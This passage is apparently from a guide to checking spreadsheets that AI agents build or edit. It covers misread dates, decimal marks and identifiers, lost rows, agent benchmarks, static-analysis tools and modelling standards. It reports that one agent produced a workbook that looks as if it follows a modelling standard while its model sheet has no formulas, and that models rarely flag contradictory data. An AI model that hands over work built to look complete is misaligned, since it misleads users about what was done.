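Changing an input shows whether the formulas respond to it, but not whether the program read the original value correctly. For example, the program may have swapped a date's day and month. Most faults of this kind arise when a program opens or imports a file and guesses each value's data type.

### How Excel stores a date

Excel stores a date as a serial number, which counts days from a starting point, and the cell's format displays it as a date. Microsoft's *Date systems in Excel* gives 5 July 2011 as 40729. If someone changes that cell's format to a plain number, it shows 40729.

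Excel stores a date as a count of days, normally from 1 January 1900. Older Mac versions counted from 1 January 1904, so they stored 5 July 2011 as 39267. The two counts for the same date always differ by 1,462 days, or four years and a day. According to Microsoft's *Differences between the 1900 and the 1904 date system in Excel*, each workbook has its own setting, so two open workbooks can use different systems.

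Excel normally converts dates when a user copies them between workbooks that use the 1900 and 1904 date systems, though it can't convert those in a copied chart. A script that copies the raw numbers doesn't convert them, so 5 July 2011 becomes 6 July 2015 or 4 July 2007, depending on the direction. The number of days between any two dates in the column stays the same, so a calculation of loan terms would still look right. Microsoft's *Change the date system, format, or two-digit year interpretation* lists the two numbers for 5 July 2007 the wrong way round, since the 1900 number is always the larger.

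Scripts can also get dates wrong by a day or two. Adding the serial number to 1 January 1900 gives a date two days late, because Excel numbers 1 January as day 1, not day 0, and counts a 29 February 1900 that never existed.

### Day first or month first

The date 03/04/2026 means 3 April in London and 4 March in New York. Excel stores it as 46115 or 46085, depending on the regional settings of the computer that opens the file. The cell then holds only that number, with no record of which date the sender meant.

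Swapped days and months are usually easy to spot in a column of daily dates. If a computer with American settings opens a British file with one row for each day of 2026, Excel leaves 221 of the dates as text because their day number is above 12 and there is no thirteenth month. Another 12, such as 4 April, are read correctly because the day and month are the same number. The other 132 become valid but wrong dates. If every real date in a column falls between the 1st and the 12th of a month, and the entries in between are text, the program almost certainly read the day and month in the wrong order.

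If a program reads day-first dates as month-first, twelve payments dated on the first of each month, from 01/01/2026 to 01/12/2026, become 1 to 12 January. Every date is still valid, so none is left as text as a sign of the error, and the year's total is correct.

Agents often read files with pandas on a server whose settings differ from the user's. Recent versions of pandas guess the day and month order from the first date in the column, and use month first if both orders are possible. A later date that doesn't fit stops the script, unless the code sets an option that turns unreadable dates into blanks. *Pandas for Reproducible Data Analysis* (2026) uses that option, then stops the script if any date is blank. An agent that sets the option without adding this check loses those dates silently.

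Stating the expected date format removes the need to guess it. *AssistedDS* (2025) reproduces a failure in which code written by a model specified dates with the year first, but the file contained "1/1/2012 0:00", so the script crashed. A crash is better than a wrong month because someone has to fix it.

Some systems have a date order built in. *QueryGraph* (2026), which plans queries across several tools, prompts its model to write every full date as month/day/year. The prompt's example is 2 February 2026, which looks the same in day/month/year order.

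### Decimal marks, percentages and units

In Germany, 1.234 means one thousand two hundred and thirty-four, but a program with English settings reads it as slightly more than one. If a German file lists invoices of 950, 1.234 and 12.500 euros, the correct total is 14,684, but a script that reads the points as decimals gets 963.734. In a file like this, the mistake causes no error unless an amount is a million or more. Pandas can't read 1.250.000 as a number because it has two points, so it would load the whole column as text, which would expose the mistake.

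*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports this fault in the scoring program for its own tests of Greek-language models. The program read 114.200 as 114.2 and marked a correct answer wrong. It also removed the comma from 3,5 and read 35, which could make a wrong answer count as correct. The fault affected only 5 of 1,100 maths answers, but the researchers noticed it late, and the paper notes that an English-language test suite would never have caught it.

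Percentages can be off by a factor of 100 because Excel stores 5% as 0.05. If a script writes 5 into the growth cell of the example workbook, growth becomes 500% a quarter and the year's revenue reaches 25,900, an obvious error. The opposite mistake is easier to overlook. If the source already gives 0.05 and the script divides it by 100, growth becomes 0.05% and revenue comes to 400.30, which could pass for a cautious forecast.

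Mixed units have the same asymmetry. In a column of subsidiaries' revenues in millions, an entry of 3,200 from a company that reports in thousands dominates the total. In a column in thousands, an entry of 3.2 from a company that reports in millions adds almost nothing to the total, when it should add 3,200. Reviewers tend to look at the largest values, but they should check the smallest ones too.

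### Identifiers that Excel treats as numbers

Identifiers such as customer numbers are labels, but Excel converts 00123 to 123 by default, according to Microsoft's *Set automatic data conversions*, and pandas does much the same. *An economic geography dataset of U.S. skill specialization, relatedness, and complexity* (2026) warns that the county code 06037 becomes 6037, which silently breaks any match with another table. Seven states, including California, have codes that start with zero, so a match that fails this way would lose their counties and keep those of other states.

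Excel also keeps only 15 digits of a number, so 12345678901234567890 becomes 12345678901234500000. The last digit of a 16-digit card number turns into zero. With 18-digit order numbers, up to a thousand consecutive orders get the same number, and a lookup returns the first match. Excel treats codes with an E between digits as scientific notation, so 123E5 becomes 12,300,000.

A long number can look damaged in Excel while the cell still holds every digit. For example, the 12-digit phone number 447700900123 appears as 4.47701E+11. Digits are lost if someone then saves the sheet as a CSV file (plain text with values separated by commas), because Excel writes what the cell displays. The next program to open the file reads 447701000000.

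CSV files don't store data types, so every program that opens one has to infer them. When an agent exports a sheet to CSV, edits it in pandas and writes it back into the workbook, pandas may infer the wrong type for any identifier. Pandas warns about some columns whose type is hard to infer. In *PandasBench* (2025), a test of pandas and similar libraries, about 10% of the input files triggered a warning that a column contained mixed types.

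Storing identifiers as text prevents these losses, but amounts must stay numbers because SUM skips text. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) examined a widely used dataset of phone company customers in which 11 of 7,043 rows have a single space in place of the total charge, which makes pandas load the whole column as text. The usual fix is to turn unreadable entries into blanks and delete those rows, which leaves 7,032 customers. The 11 deleted customers were new and had not yet been billed, so their correct charge was zero. None of the high-accuracy studies that the paper surveyed mentions the problem.

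### How often gene names turn into dates

The best figures on type conversion come from genetics, where Excel turns the gene names SEPT2 and MARCH1 into 2-Sep and 1-Mar. In *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (2016), Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta screened 35,175 Excel files attached to papers in 18 journals from 2005 to 2015. Of the 3,597 papers with gene lists, 704 (19.6%) had errors, confirmed by opening the files. In 166 of the 987 affected files, no other column identified the genes, so a reader couldn't work out the original names.

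Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021), in *Gene name errors*, repeated the analysis for 2014 to 2020 and found errors in 3,436 of 11,117 articles with Excel gene lists, or 30.9%. The yearly rate stayed between 28% and 33%, so the publicity around the first study seems to have changed little. The higher figure doesn't mean the problem grew, because the second study covered many more journals and also searched for the five-digit serial numbers left behind when someone reformats a converted date. Both studies count a paper as affected if it has even one wrong name, so they don't measure the share of names that are wrong.

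Whether a gene name is converted to a date also depends on the computer's language settings. Abeysooriya and colleagues found the gene AGO2 changed to Aug-02, probably on a computer set to Italian, Spanish or Portuguese, and TAMM41 changed to Jan-41, because the Finnish for January is *tammikuu*. Advice about which program is safe goes out of date. In 2016 LibreOffice converted gene names and Google Sheets did not, but in the 2021 study Google Sheets converted them and LibreOffice did not.

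The committee that names human genes eventually renamed the affected genes, so SEPT1 is now SEPTIN1 and MARCH1 is MARCHF1. Abeysooriya and colleagues counted 1,544 gene names in other species that Excel still converts. In June 2022, 28 of 81 files with gene names (34.6%) still had date errors, according to a small check in *Gene Updater* (2022).

In 2022 Microsoft introduced a setting to turn off some automatic conversions, but according to its *Control data conversions in Excel*, the setting did not yet cover dates. Fifadra (2023), in *Control data conversions in Excel for Windows and Mac*, announced a wider version that covers leading zeros, long numbers, digits around the letter E and date-like text. It doesn't work while a macro is running, and Excel may still treat the hyphenated JAN-1 as a date. Many users commenting on the announcement complain that conversions continue with every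 option switched off. One of them describes only a phone number displayed in scientific notation, which the setting doesn't control, but others report lost data.

Turning the setting on in one copy of Excel also doesn't protect the next person who opens the CSV file. A more dependable method is to import the file through Power Query, Excel's import tool, and set the identifier columns to text before loading.

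### Rows that disappear or multiply

In 2020 England lost track of thousands of COVID-19 cases because a spreadsheet ran out of rows. Laboratories sent their results to Public Health England (PHE) as CSV files, and an automatic process copied them into Excel templates. According to BBC News's *Excel: Why using Microsoft's tool caused Covid-19 results to be lost* (2020), PHE's developers had chosen the old XLS format for the templates. FlowingData's *Excel spreadsheet limit leads to 16,000 Covid-19 cases left off daily count* (2020) gives that format's limit as 65,536 rows, compared with 1,048,576 in the current format. Each test took up several rows, so a template held about 1,400 cases, and the process left out the rest.

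Public Health England's *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* (2020) gives a figure of 15,841 cases reported late between 25 September and 2 October, 11,968 of them from the last three days. The people who tested positive had received their results, but contact tracers had not received their records. PHE responded by splitting large files into smaller ones.

Researchers disagree about how much harm the error did. *Does Contact Tracing Work?* (Fetzer and Graeber, 2020) used it as a natural experiment and estimated that it led to more than 125,000 additional infections and 1,500 deaths. *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event* (Findlater et al., 2023) followed the affected people and their contacts. Tracing took about three days longer, but hospital admissions and deaths among the contacts were no higher than in a comparison group. The 2023 study identified the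 people affected, whereas the earlier estimate relied on regional data, but it could have missed a small effect on deaths and didn't include contacts whom nobody reported.

Agents can also produce too many rows. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to combine three files, each with 8,760 hourly measurements of the Earth's magnetic field. The files had no headings, so pandas used the first row of data as column names. Joining the files produced a table 260 times too long, with no error message. A simple check on the number of rows caught the problem, and the agent corrected its code on the next attempt.

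A milder version occurs when a lookup table lists a customer twice, so each of that customer's orders appears twice in the joined table. In pandas, the option `validate="m:1"` stops the script if this happens.

### What tests of agents have measured

There is little evidence on how often agents make these mistakes. *RADAR* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models with access to Python on 53 data tasks, using both clean tables and tables with planted faults. With clean tables, OpenAI's o4-mini answered every task correctly. When up to a tenth of the rows had inconsistent formats, such as "22 lbs" beside "22" or dates in different styles, its accuracy fell to 79.2%, and GPT-4.1's fell from 98.1% to 73.6%. The prompt had warned the models to look for such faults. These models are now old, and newer ones probably do better.

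Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrustDABench*, tested eight later models on CSV and Excel files. In one part they changed the form of the data but not its meaning, for example by converting units together with their labels. Even the most consistent model, Claude Sonnet 5, got 9.1% of the questions wrong that it had answered correctly before the change. That figure averages many kinds of change, so it isn't a rate for unit errors. Every model had the most trouble with added rows clearly marked as not being data, which is a reason to look for subtotals and notes in any table an agent has summed.

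Shi and colleagues also gave the models files with contradictory values, or with the same heading on two different columns. The models almost never refused or asked for clarification, averaging 0.46 on a scale where 100 means doing so every time. If a heading gives amounts in thousands and a footnote gives them in millions, a user should expect the agent to pick one without mentioning the conflict.

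Tests of date reading mostly don't check whether a model gets the day and month in the right order. *Date Fragments* (2025) contains 6,500 examples in many regional formats. But the grading instructions for such questions in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) accept any valid reading of an ambiguous date, so a model that always put the month first would lose no points. Kaye (2026), in *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations*, also accepted both British and American dates when testing five small models on converting dates and numbers between English and German. The best of them scored 92% on converting numbers into German and 64% on converting dates into English. These models can run on a home graphics card, so their scores are a poor guide to how leading agents perform. Nobody seems to have published a rate at which current agents confuse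 day and month, or decimal marks and thousands separators, in real workbooks.

### Checking a file

Since agents rarely ask, the instruction should settle what the file leaves open. For example:

> Dates in the source are day/month/year. Store them as real dates and display them as YYYY-MM-DD. Amounts are in thousands of euros, with a comma as the decimal mark. Keep customer and order numbers as text. Tell me the number of rows in the source, after each step and in the final file, and list any rows you drop.

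There is modest evidence that guidance in the prompt helps. In Kaye's tests, describing the number conventions raised the average score from 49.8% to 53.8% when the prompt also named the countries. Without the countries, the gain was smaller and was not statistically significant by the study's own threshold. Shi and colleagues found that warnings in the prompt made models object to faulty data more often, though they still did not object often.

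The reviewer should look at a CSV source in a text editor. Excel applies the same conversions when it opens the source, so a damaged identifier in the spreadsheet would appear to match the original.

The reviewer should next compare the row counts before and after each step. A filter should remove rows, and a lookup should leave their number unchanged. Each difference needs a reason, such as "11 rows without a charge". A sheet with exactly 65,536 or 1,048,576 rows has probably hit a row limit. The counts can match even if one row was lost and another duplicated, so the reviewer should also compare the number of distinct identifiers.

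After that, the reviewer lists what each column contains. In Excel, `COUNT` counts numbers and dates, and `COUNTA` counts everything that isn't empty, so `=COUNTA(C2:C5001)-COUNT(C2:C5001)` normally gives the number of text entries. `MIN` and `MAX` give the range. An invented file of 5,000 invoices from 2026 might produce this list:

| Column | Numbers or dates | Text | Lowest | Highest | Likely fault |
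|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer number | 5,000 | 0 | 421 | 98114 | Leading zeros lost |
| Order number | 5,000 | 0 | 202600000000001000 | 202600000000419000 | Digits after the 15th replaced by zeros |
| Invoice date | 1,973 | 3,027 | 1 January | 12 December | Day and month swapped |
| Amount (thousands) | 4,989 | 11 | 0.85 | 48,200 | 11 amounts missing from totals, and perhaps some in millions |

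For a column of names or codes, both gene studies recommend sorting in ascending order, which brings any dates and numbers to the top.

Finally, the totals should match a figure from outside the file, such as the ledger's report. Modellers can build this comparison into the workbook as a formula. Comparing grand totals reveals misread decimal marks and missing amounts, but not swapped dates when all the payments stay within the same year. In the example of the twelve monthly payments, only a month-by-month comparison would show that all of them had been dated January.

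## Running static analysis and smell detection

Static analysis needs only the file, whereas most of the checks so far also need something from outside it, such as the original workbook, a source document or a result worked out by hand. A program reads the formulas and layout and reports whatever looks wrong. This works because people build spreadsheets in repetitive blocks, so a formula that breaks the pattern is often a mistake. The program will usually miss a wrong formula that is repeated in every cell of a block.

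### Excel's own rules

Microsoft lists nine rules that Excel applies in the background. One would mark the short total in F2, and others mark formulas that don't match their neighbours, formulas that refer to empty cells, and numbers stored as text. Another marks numbers typed over formulas, but only in the calculated columns of Excel's formal tables. The revenue row on the Model sheet is an ordinary range, so Excel won't flag a pasted 115.7625 in E2 with a triangle.

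The rule about matching neighbours misses many inconsistencies. Dou, Cheung and Wei (2014) explain in *Is Spreadsheet Ambiguity Harmful?* that Excel marks a formula only if it differs from the cells on both sides and those two match each other. They confirmed 319 rows or columns in real spreadsheets where some cells departed from the common calculation, and Excel 2010 warned about 12 of them.

This rule can easily miss errors made by an agent's script. In an earlier example, a script wrote the text of C2 unchanged into D2 and E2. The three formulas differ in relative notation because they all refer to B2, which is one column to the left of C2, two to the left of D2 and three to the left of E2. No cell has two matching neighbours, so Excel has nothing to compare it with.

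The rule on numbers stored as text has the opposite problem. Microsoft advises converting such cells to numbers, which is right for amounts but would strip the leading zeros from customer numbers correctly stored as text.

A file can look cleaner than it is in Excel for the web, which Microsoft says can't apply the error-checking rules, so the reviewer has to open the file in the desktop program. Warnings dismissed with "Ignore Error" also stay hidden until a user chooses Reset Ignored Errors in the formula options, which restores them on every sheet.

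### Formula smells

In programming, a "smell" is a pattern in code that often accompanies errors but doesn't prove one. *Detecting and Refactoring Code Smells in Spreadsheet Formulas* (Hermans, Pinzger and van Deursen, 2013) adapts five code smells to spreadsheets. For each smell, a program counts something in the formula and compares the count with thresholds derived from the EUSES corpus, a public collection of more than 4,000 real spreadsheets. About 30% of the distinct formulas are above the lowest threshold and 10% are above the highest.

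| Smell | What the program counts | Lowest threshold | Highest threshold | Spreadsheets with a formula above the highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple operations | Functions in the formula | 4 | 9 | 6.3% |
| Multiple references | Ranges it refers to | 3 | 6 | 6.3% |
| Conditional complexity | Conditions such as `IF` | 2 | 4 | 1.1% |
| Long calculation chain | Steps back to the first input | 4 | 7 | 3.3% |
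| Duplicated formulas | Formulas on the sheet that share a part with it | 6 | 13 | 3.7% |

The thresholds therefore reflect how unusual a formula is, not how likely it is to be wrong. Hermans and colleagues showed ten employees of Robeco, a Dutch asset manager, the results for a spreadsheet each of them worked with. Nine agreed with the program about every formula it had marked. One formula drew on 17 ranges, and one employee needed ten minutes to explain a formula.

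Smell detection is good at finding formulas that people can't check quickly, but it is less clear whether those formulas contain more errors. Koch, Hofer and Wotawa (2018) develop smell detectors in *On the Refinement of Spreadsheet Smells by means of Structure Information*, but they write that substantial evidence linking smells to faults is missing. A short total such as `=SUM(B2:D2)` has only one function and one range, so a complexity check won't flag it even if the range is wrong.

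Only the duplication smell exposed actual errors at Robeco. In two cases it picked out a formula that was almost the same as the others in its column, and the owners confirmed that both were wrong. Excel had marked one but missed the other because the cells were not next to each other.

### Finding cells that break a pattern

With the pasted number in E2, the Model sheet looks like this in relative notation:

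| | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | `=RC[-1]*(1+Inputs!R2C2)` | same as C2 | 115.7625 | `=SUM(RC[-4]:RC[-1])` |
| Cost | `=R[-1]C*Inputs!R3C2` | same as B3 | same as B3 | same as B3 | same as F2 |
| Profit | `=R[-2]C-R[-1]C` | same as B4 | same as B4 | same as B4 | same as B4 |

A program needs a rule to decide that E2 belongs with C2 and D2. Dou and colleagues' tool, AmCheck, looks for runs of cells in a row or column that should all do the same calculation. It finds one formula pattern that covers as many of the cells as possible, then reports the cells with a different formula or none. In the EUSES corpus, 27.3% of the spreadsheets with formulas had at least one such run, and missing formulas were more common than inconsistent ones.

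Dou and colleagues checked 700 of the tool's warnings by hand and found 319 justified. They drew 100 from each of seven groups, sorted by how well the pattern fitted the cells, but the groups differed greatly in size. After weighting by group size, we can estimate that about 37% of all the tool's warnings are justified, and about 86% of those where the pattern fits at least 80% of the cells. In the group where the pattern fitted every cell, 95 of the 100 warnings were justified even though all the numbers agreed with the pattern. The pasted 115.7625 is a case of this kind.

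AmCheck would still miss E2, because it recognises a row only if each formula refers to cells in its own column, but each quarter's revenue refers to the previous quarter. Dou, Xu and colleagues (2017) removed this restriction in *CACheck* after finding that 21% of such runs refer to other rows or columns.

### ExceLint step by step

*ExceLint* (Barowy, Berger and Zorn, 2018) scores how far each formula disturbs the layout of the sheet. The tool first turns every reference into a vector of four numbers that give the columns across, the rows down, whether the reference leaves the sheet, and whether the formula contains a constant. Columns and rows are counted from the formula's own cell for relative references and from the top left corner of the sheet for absolute ones. For example, the formula `=B2-B3` in B4 refers to cells two rows and one row above it, which gives (0, −2, 0, 0) and (0,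 −1, 0, 0).

It then adds a formula's vectors into a single "fingerprint". B4 and every other profit cell get (0, −3, 0, 0). The total in F2 refers to the four cells on its left and gets (−10, 0, 0, 0), but a total that stops one column short gets (−9, 0, 0, 0).

Next, the tool divides the sheet into rectangles whose cells share a fingerprint. It measures how fragmented the result is by normalised entropy,

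η = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ / log *n*

where *p*ᵢ is the share of cells in rectangle *i* and *n* is the number of cells. A sheet with one rectangle has an entropy of 0, and a sheet where every cell stands alone has an entropy of 1.

Finally, the tool tries out repairs. It gives a suspect cell the fingerprint of a neighbouring rectangle and calculates the score

*S* = *t* / (*h* × *d*)

where *t* is the number of cells in that neighbouring rectangle, *h* is the fall in entropy and *d* is the distance the references have to move. High scores go to repairs that move few references to match a large block. Dividing by the fall in entropy favours small repairs, because two large blocks that differ are probably meant to differ.

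Suppose E3, the fourth-quarter cost, contains `=D2*Inputs!$B$3`, which uses the third quarter's revenue. The cell shows 66.15 instead of 69.4575. If we count only the 15 cells from B2 to F4, the sheet has six rectangles and an entropy of 0.605. Repairing E3 to match B3:D3 leaves five rectangles and an entropy of 0.550. Three cells already have the target pattern and one reference moves by one column, so the score is 3 / (0.055 × 1), or about 54. Changing B3:D3 to match E3 would lower the entropy by the same amount, but only one cell has that pattern and three references must move. That repair scores 1 / (0.055 × 3), or about 6, so ExceLint flags E3.

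ExceLint can miss two kinds of error. It proposes repairs only between formulas, so the pasted number in E2 appears in a different colour on its map of the sheet but never in its ranked list of warnings. Barowy and colleagues found that missing formulas rarely made a calculation wrong, but a pasted number can become wrong as soon as someone changes an input. The fingerprint also ignores arithmetic operators. If C4 contains `=C2+C3`, it has the same fingerprint as the correct subtraction, so ExceLint doesn't flag a second-quarter profit of 168 that should be 42.

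The table applies three methods to faults on the Model sheet. Its entries are based on the methods' published descriptions, not on a test run.

| Fault | Excel's rules | Comparing formulas in relative notation | ExceLint's ranked warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115.7625 pasted into E2 | No | Yes | No |
| F2 one column short | Yes | Yes, differs from F3 | Yes, but F2 and F3 look equally suspect |
| E3 uses the third quarter's revenue | No, its neighbours D3 and F3 differ | Yes | Yes |
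| C4 adds cost to revenue | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dollar signs missing across C2:E2 | Only the rule on empty cells | No | No |
| Quarterly growth treated as annual across C2:E2 | No | No | No |

### Precision and recall

Researchers score these tools by precision, the share of warnings that are right, and recall, the share of real faults that the tool finds.

| Tool | Test files | What counts as a hit | Precision | Recall |
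|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmCheck | EUSES | Row or column with a smell | 71.9% | 60.3% |
| CACheck | EUSES | Row or column with a smell | 86.8% | 71.0% |
| CACheck | Enron spreadsheets | Row or column with a smell | 87.2% | 72.7% |
| CUSTODES | 70 EUSES files | Formula that is clearly wrong | 20.3% | 61.2% |
| ExceLint | The same 70 files | Formula that is clearly wrong | 64.1% | 62.1% |

The figures for CACheck and ExceLint measure different things, and the choice of what to count can change a tool's measured precision a lot. CUSTODES, an older tool that groups similar cells and reports the outliers, had a precision of 62% when its developers counted smells, but 20.3% on the same 70 files when Barowy and colleagues counted only formulas that were clearly wrong.

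ExceLint's averages also look better than its totals. Across the 70 files, it gave 89 correct warnings and 223 false ones, so 29% were right. Its 64.1% precision is an average over files that counts files with no warnings as 100% precise. There were 33 such files, 22 of which had no errors to find.

Recall is harder to trust. Barowy and colleagues spent 34 hours checking the files with ExceLint's own colour map and found 397 errors, but this method may favour the tool. They expect the real recall to be lower, since experts in each subject would probably have found more errors.

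### Excel and Spreadsheet Professional against human inspectors

Aurigemma and Panko compared error-checking software with people on mistakes that nobody had planted. Five students each had to run Excel's error checking and a commercial tool, Spreadsheet Professional, on 50 student forecasts. Six forecasts were too long for the student version of Spreadsheet Professional, which left 44 with 97 errors. The five students already knew where every error was, so they only had to say whether the software had marked it in a way that might help an inspector. They were told to give the software the benefit of the doubt.

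With 97 errors, five students and two tools, there were 970 chances to record a useful warning, and the students recorded five (0.52%). All five came from the same student, so the other four either missed these warnings or thought them useless. Counting each error once is a fairer measure of the tools, since running the same program five times doesn't produce new warnings. By that count, the tools helped with only 5 of the 97 errors.

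Other students, each inspecting one forecast without knowing whether it contained errors, found 54 of the 97. They found 69% of execution errors and 48% of planning errors. The software recorded three useful warnings for execution errors and two for planning errors, although planning errors were five times as common. It has nothing to mark when a wrong method is applied consistently, as in the earlier example of costs based on the previous quarter's revenue.

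Earlier tests had made the software look much better. In 2001, Nixon and O'Hara planted 17 errors in a company's spreadsheet, and the best tool they tested, SpACE, caught 84%. In 2004, Warren Anderson planted 15 errors of varied kinds. On average, the tools caught 27% and people caught 37%. The tools found 82% of the numbers stored as text, which only 15% of people noticed, but none of the typing errors in the data. Aurigemma and Panko suspect that people who plant errors tend to choose the kinds that software looks for.

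The strongest contrary evidence comes from the 50 working spreadsheets that Powell, Baker and Lawson audited. Maps of the formulas turned up 43% of the errors, Spreadsheet Professional's tests 35%, and reading the remaining formulas 17.8%. The auditors ran the software first, so reading could find only the errors it had missed, and nobody knows how many errors both missed. Aurigemma and Panko point out that they tested only the warnings, not the maps. I think the maps explain much of the difference between the two studies, because a person looking at a map can use their knowledge of what the sheet is for.

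### False alarms and repeated faults

Every false alarm takes time to dismiss. ExceLint gave about 3.5 warnings for each real error in the 70 files, and CUSTODES gave 36. At a minute per warning, finding each error would take a few minutes with ExceLint and more than half an hour with CUSTODES. One Robeco employee found Excel's triangles annoying because they covered so many cells, and liked the new tool's colours because they showed which ones to ignore.

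Many false alarms have simple causes. Years used as column headings look like data and caused 92 of 133 false alarms in the better-fitting groups of AmCheck's warnings. Koch and colleagues ran a smell check for cells of an unexpected type on 16 homework spreadsheets and judged 20 of its 180 warnings relevant. A tool may also report every copy of a formula separately. When Koch and colleagues grouped the copies, the number of warnings about long calculation chains fell from 84,031 to 4,879.

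Comparing neighbouring cells also assumes that most of them are right. Barowy and colleagues ran ExceLint on the Reinhart and Rogoff workbook, and it found the formulas that left out five countries. But it labelled four correct cells as the error because they stood beside a longer row of faulty ones, and the tool treats the smaller group as the mistake. A reader who looks at both groups sees the problem at once, but accepting the proposed repair would have spread the fault to the four correct cells. If those four had also been wrong, the tool would have found nothing to report.

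### Joining static analysis to language models

Language models can use the same grouping to read a large sheet. *A Compact Formula-Aware Spreadsheet Abstraction for Large Language Models* (Cheng, 2026) describes a program that sends the model a summary first. In the paper's example, 909 rows of sales become five short entries, one per column, each with the column's heading, data type and first and last few values. The entry for the total price also includes a single formula, `=RC[-1]*RC[-2]`. The model then requests any other data it needs.

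Cheng, whose company sells the tool, tested it with GPT-4.1 on 50 requests. In the 27 that needed more data, the model requested 77% fewer cells with the summary than without it. Cheng ran every request three times. The model failed at least once on 22 requests without the summary, and 16 of those came out right all three times with it. Some of that gain may be luck, since Cheng chose those 22 because they had failed without the summary, and the paper gives no matching figure for the other 28.

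The method groups only columns, so a financial model with its quarters running across the page, like the Model sheet, would reach the language model cell by cell. The test also measured answers to users' requests, not errors found. Cheng proposes running static checks on AI-written formulas before the user sees them, but did not test this.

Work on automatic repair has so far concentrated on visible errors. *Benchmark Dataset Generation and Evaluation for Excel Formula Repair with LLMs* (2025) gives a model the faulty formula and the surrounding sheet, but covers only formulas that fail when Excel runs them, not those that return a believable wrong number.

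### Do these tools suit agents?

The test files are old and human-made. Researchers assembled the EUSES corpus in 2005, and the Enron files date from around the company's collapse in 2001. Nobody seems to have published precision or recall for these tools on agent-built workbooks.

These tools probably have lower recall on spreadsheets made by agents. A person who drags a formula across a row and later types over one cell leaves the kind of break the tools look for. An agent often writes a whole row with one loop, so a mistake in the formula appears in every cell. In the Procter & Gamble model described earlier, the agent calculated the debt ratio from a mistaken definition, which it could have repeated in every year without breaking any pattern. A script that opens a workbook with `data_only` turned on and then saves it removes every formula, leaving none for the tools to compare.

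Other agent errors do break patterns. When an agent adds to an existing workbook, its formulas sit next to older ones that a person wrote. Inserting a row with openpyxl leaves formulas pointing at the wrong cells, and the formulas next to the new row may no longer match each other. Schnoor's column of 1,000 different formulas would stand out on any map.

Counting distinct formulas helps when a fault is uniform. In relative notation, a formula copied across a row counts once, and the 426,986 formulas in the EUSES corpus reduce to 55,736 distinct ones, about one in eight. A forecast with nearly as many distinct formulas as formula cells was probably built cell by cell. When the count is low, reading every distinct formula is the best defence against a fault repeated across a row.

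### Which tools to run first, and how to sort the warnings

The reviewer starts with Excel's own checks because they are free. In the desktop program, this means recalculating the file, resetting the ignored errors, switching on every rule and stepping through the results. The reviewer then lists or maps the distinct formulas on each sheet, which a short script can do. Commercial tools such as Spreadsheet Detective give matching formulas the same colour. ExceLint is free, but Barowy and colleagues built it for Excel 2010 to 2016, so it may not run in a current version. The reviewer can check for complexity smells last.

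If the agent edited an existing workbook, running the same tools on the original shows which warnings are new. Those usually deserve attention first, though an old warning can still point to an error that affects the answer.

The reviewer then merges warnings about copies of the same formula and uses Trace Dependents to see which flagged cells feed a figure that someone will rely on. Among those cells, the reviewer first checks error values and formulas whose references don't match those in neighbouring cells, then typed-in numbers among formulas. If anyone plans to change the inputs, the typed-in numbers come first. For each mismatch, the reviewer reads both versions of the formula before changing either. If a formula is flagged only for its length, the reviewer works out one cell by hand and compares the result.

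## Building integrity checks and following modelling standards

Static analysis compares formulas with their neighbours, so it seldom detects a mismatch between two figures that must agree. The builder of a workbook can add formulas, called integrity checks, that test whether such figures match. Professional modelling standards recommend these checks, along with layout rules that make errors harder to make and easier to find. A recipient can give the agent a standard to follow and then use that standard to judge the returned file.

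### What the standards require

*The FAST Standard* (FAST Standard Organisation, 2019) sets out numbered rules for financial models, some as detailed as the colour of text. Two ICAEW documents are broader. ICAEW wrote its *Financial Modelling Code* (2024) after comparing seven organisations' methods, and its *20 principles for good spreadsheet practice* (2024) apply to any spreadsheet. The table lists the main rules these documents share.

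| Rule | Error it prevents or exposes |
|---|---|
| Keep inputs, calculations and outputs in separate places | A user types over a formula while updating an assumption, or updates one copy of an input and misses another |
| Use one formula across each row | A single period holds a pasted number or a shifted reference |
| Keep constants out of formulas | The growth formula contains 5%, so a change on the Inputs sheet has no effect |
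| Label the unit of each row | A formula multiplies a price per tonne by a quantity in thousands of tonnes |
| State a sign convention | A formula adds a cost that it should subtract |
| Mark the input cells | An invented assumption looks like a calculated result |

The one-formula rule saves reviewers the most time, but a formula that is wrong in every column still satisfies it. FAST also has a rule against ranges that cover only part of a row, which the formula in F2 breaks when its range stops at D2.

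The rule on constants has sensible exceptions. ICAEW's Code accepts a typed 24 for the hours in a day, but not for the number of staff a company hires, because that number could change.

The example workbook, though small, breaks several rules. Its opening revenue of 100 is an input on the calculation sheet, and its formulas refer directly to the growth rate on another sheet. Both FAST and the Code recommend first linking the rate into a cell near the calculation, so that a reviewer can see a formula and everything it uses on one screen.

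FAST also advises against using row totals in later calculations, but F4 subtracts one row total, F3, from another, F2. If F4 added up the four quarterly profits instead, the year's profit would still be the correct 172.405 even if the range in F2 were too short.

Agents can produce workbooks that look as if they follow a modelling standard but don't. *MBABench* describes a workbook whose model sheet has only a few lines of text and no formulas, although its other sheets are fully structured and styled.

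### Where the standards disagree

On FAST calculation sheets, figures are normally positive, and the label shows whether money comes in or goes out. On presentation sheets, money going out is negative. ICAEW's Code recommends one convention throughout the model. Mixing conventions can produce wrong results. For example, if a formula subtracts the year's cost but takes it from a presentation sheet, where it appears as −258.6075, it gives a profit of 689.62 instead of 172.405.

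Colour conventions also conflict. Blue text marks a link from another sheet in a FAST model, but a typed input in many other models. The Code recommends marking inputs with a fill colour or border, rather than by font colour alone.

Excel lets a builder name a cell, so a formula can use `GrowthRate` instead of `Inputs!$B$2`. FAST bans names, with a few exceptions, because a name doesn't show which cells it covers. The Spreadsheet Standards Review Board (SSRB), which publishes a rival standard, strongly recommends them. The Code allows either approach.

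FAST requires each formula to fit on one line and be no longer than the modeller's thumb, while ICAEW's principles suggest line breaks to make complex formulas readable. The principles also recommend dynamic arrays, where one formula fills many cells, but ICAEW's Code advises against array formulas. The Code may mean only the older kind of array formula, but it doesn't distinguish between the two.

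An agent told to "follow best practice" can choose among conflicting rules. The instruction should name one standard and specify the sign and colour conventions.

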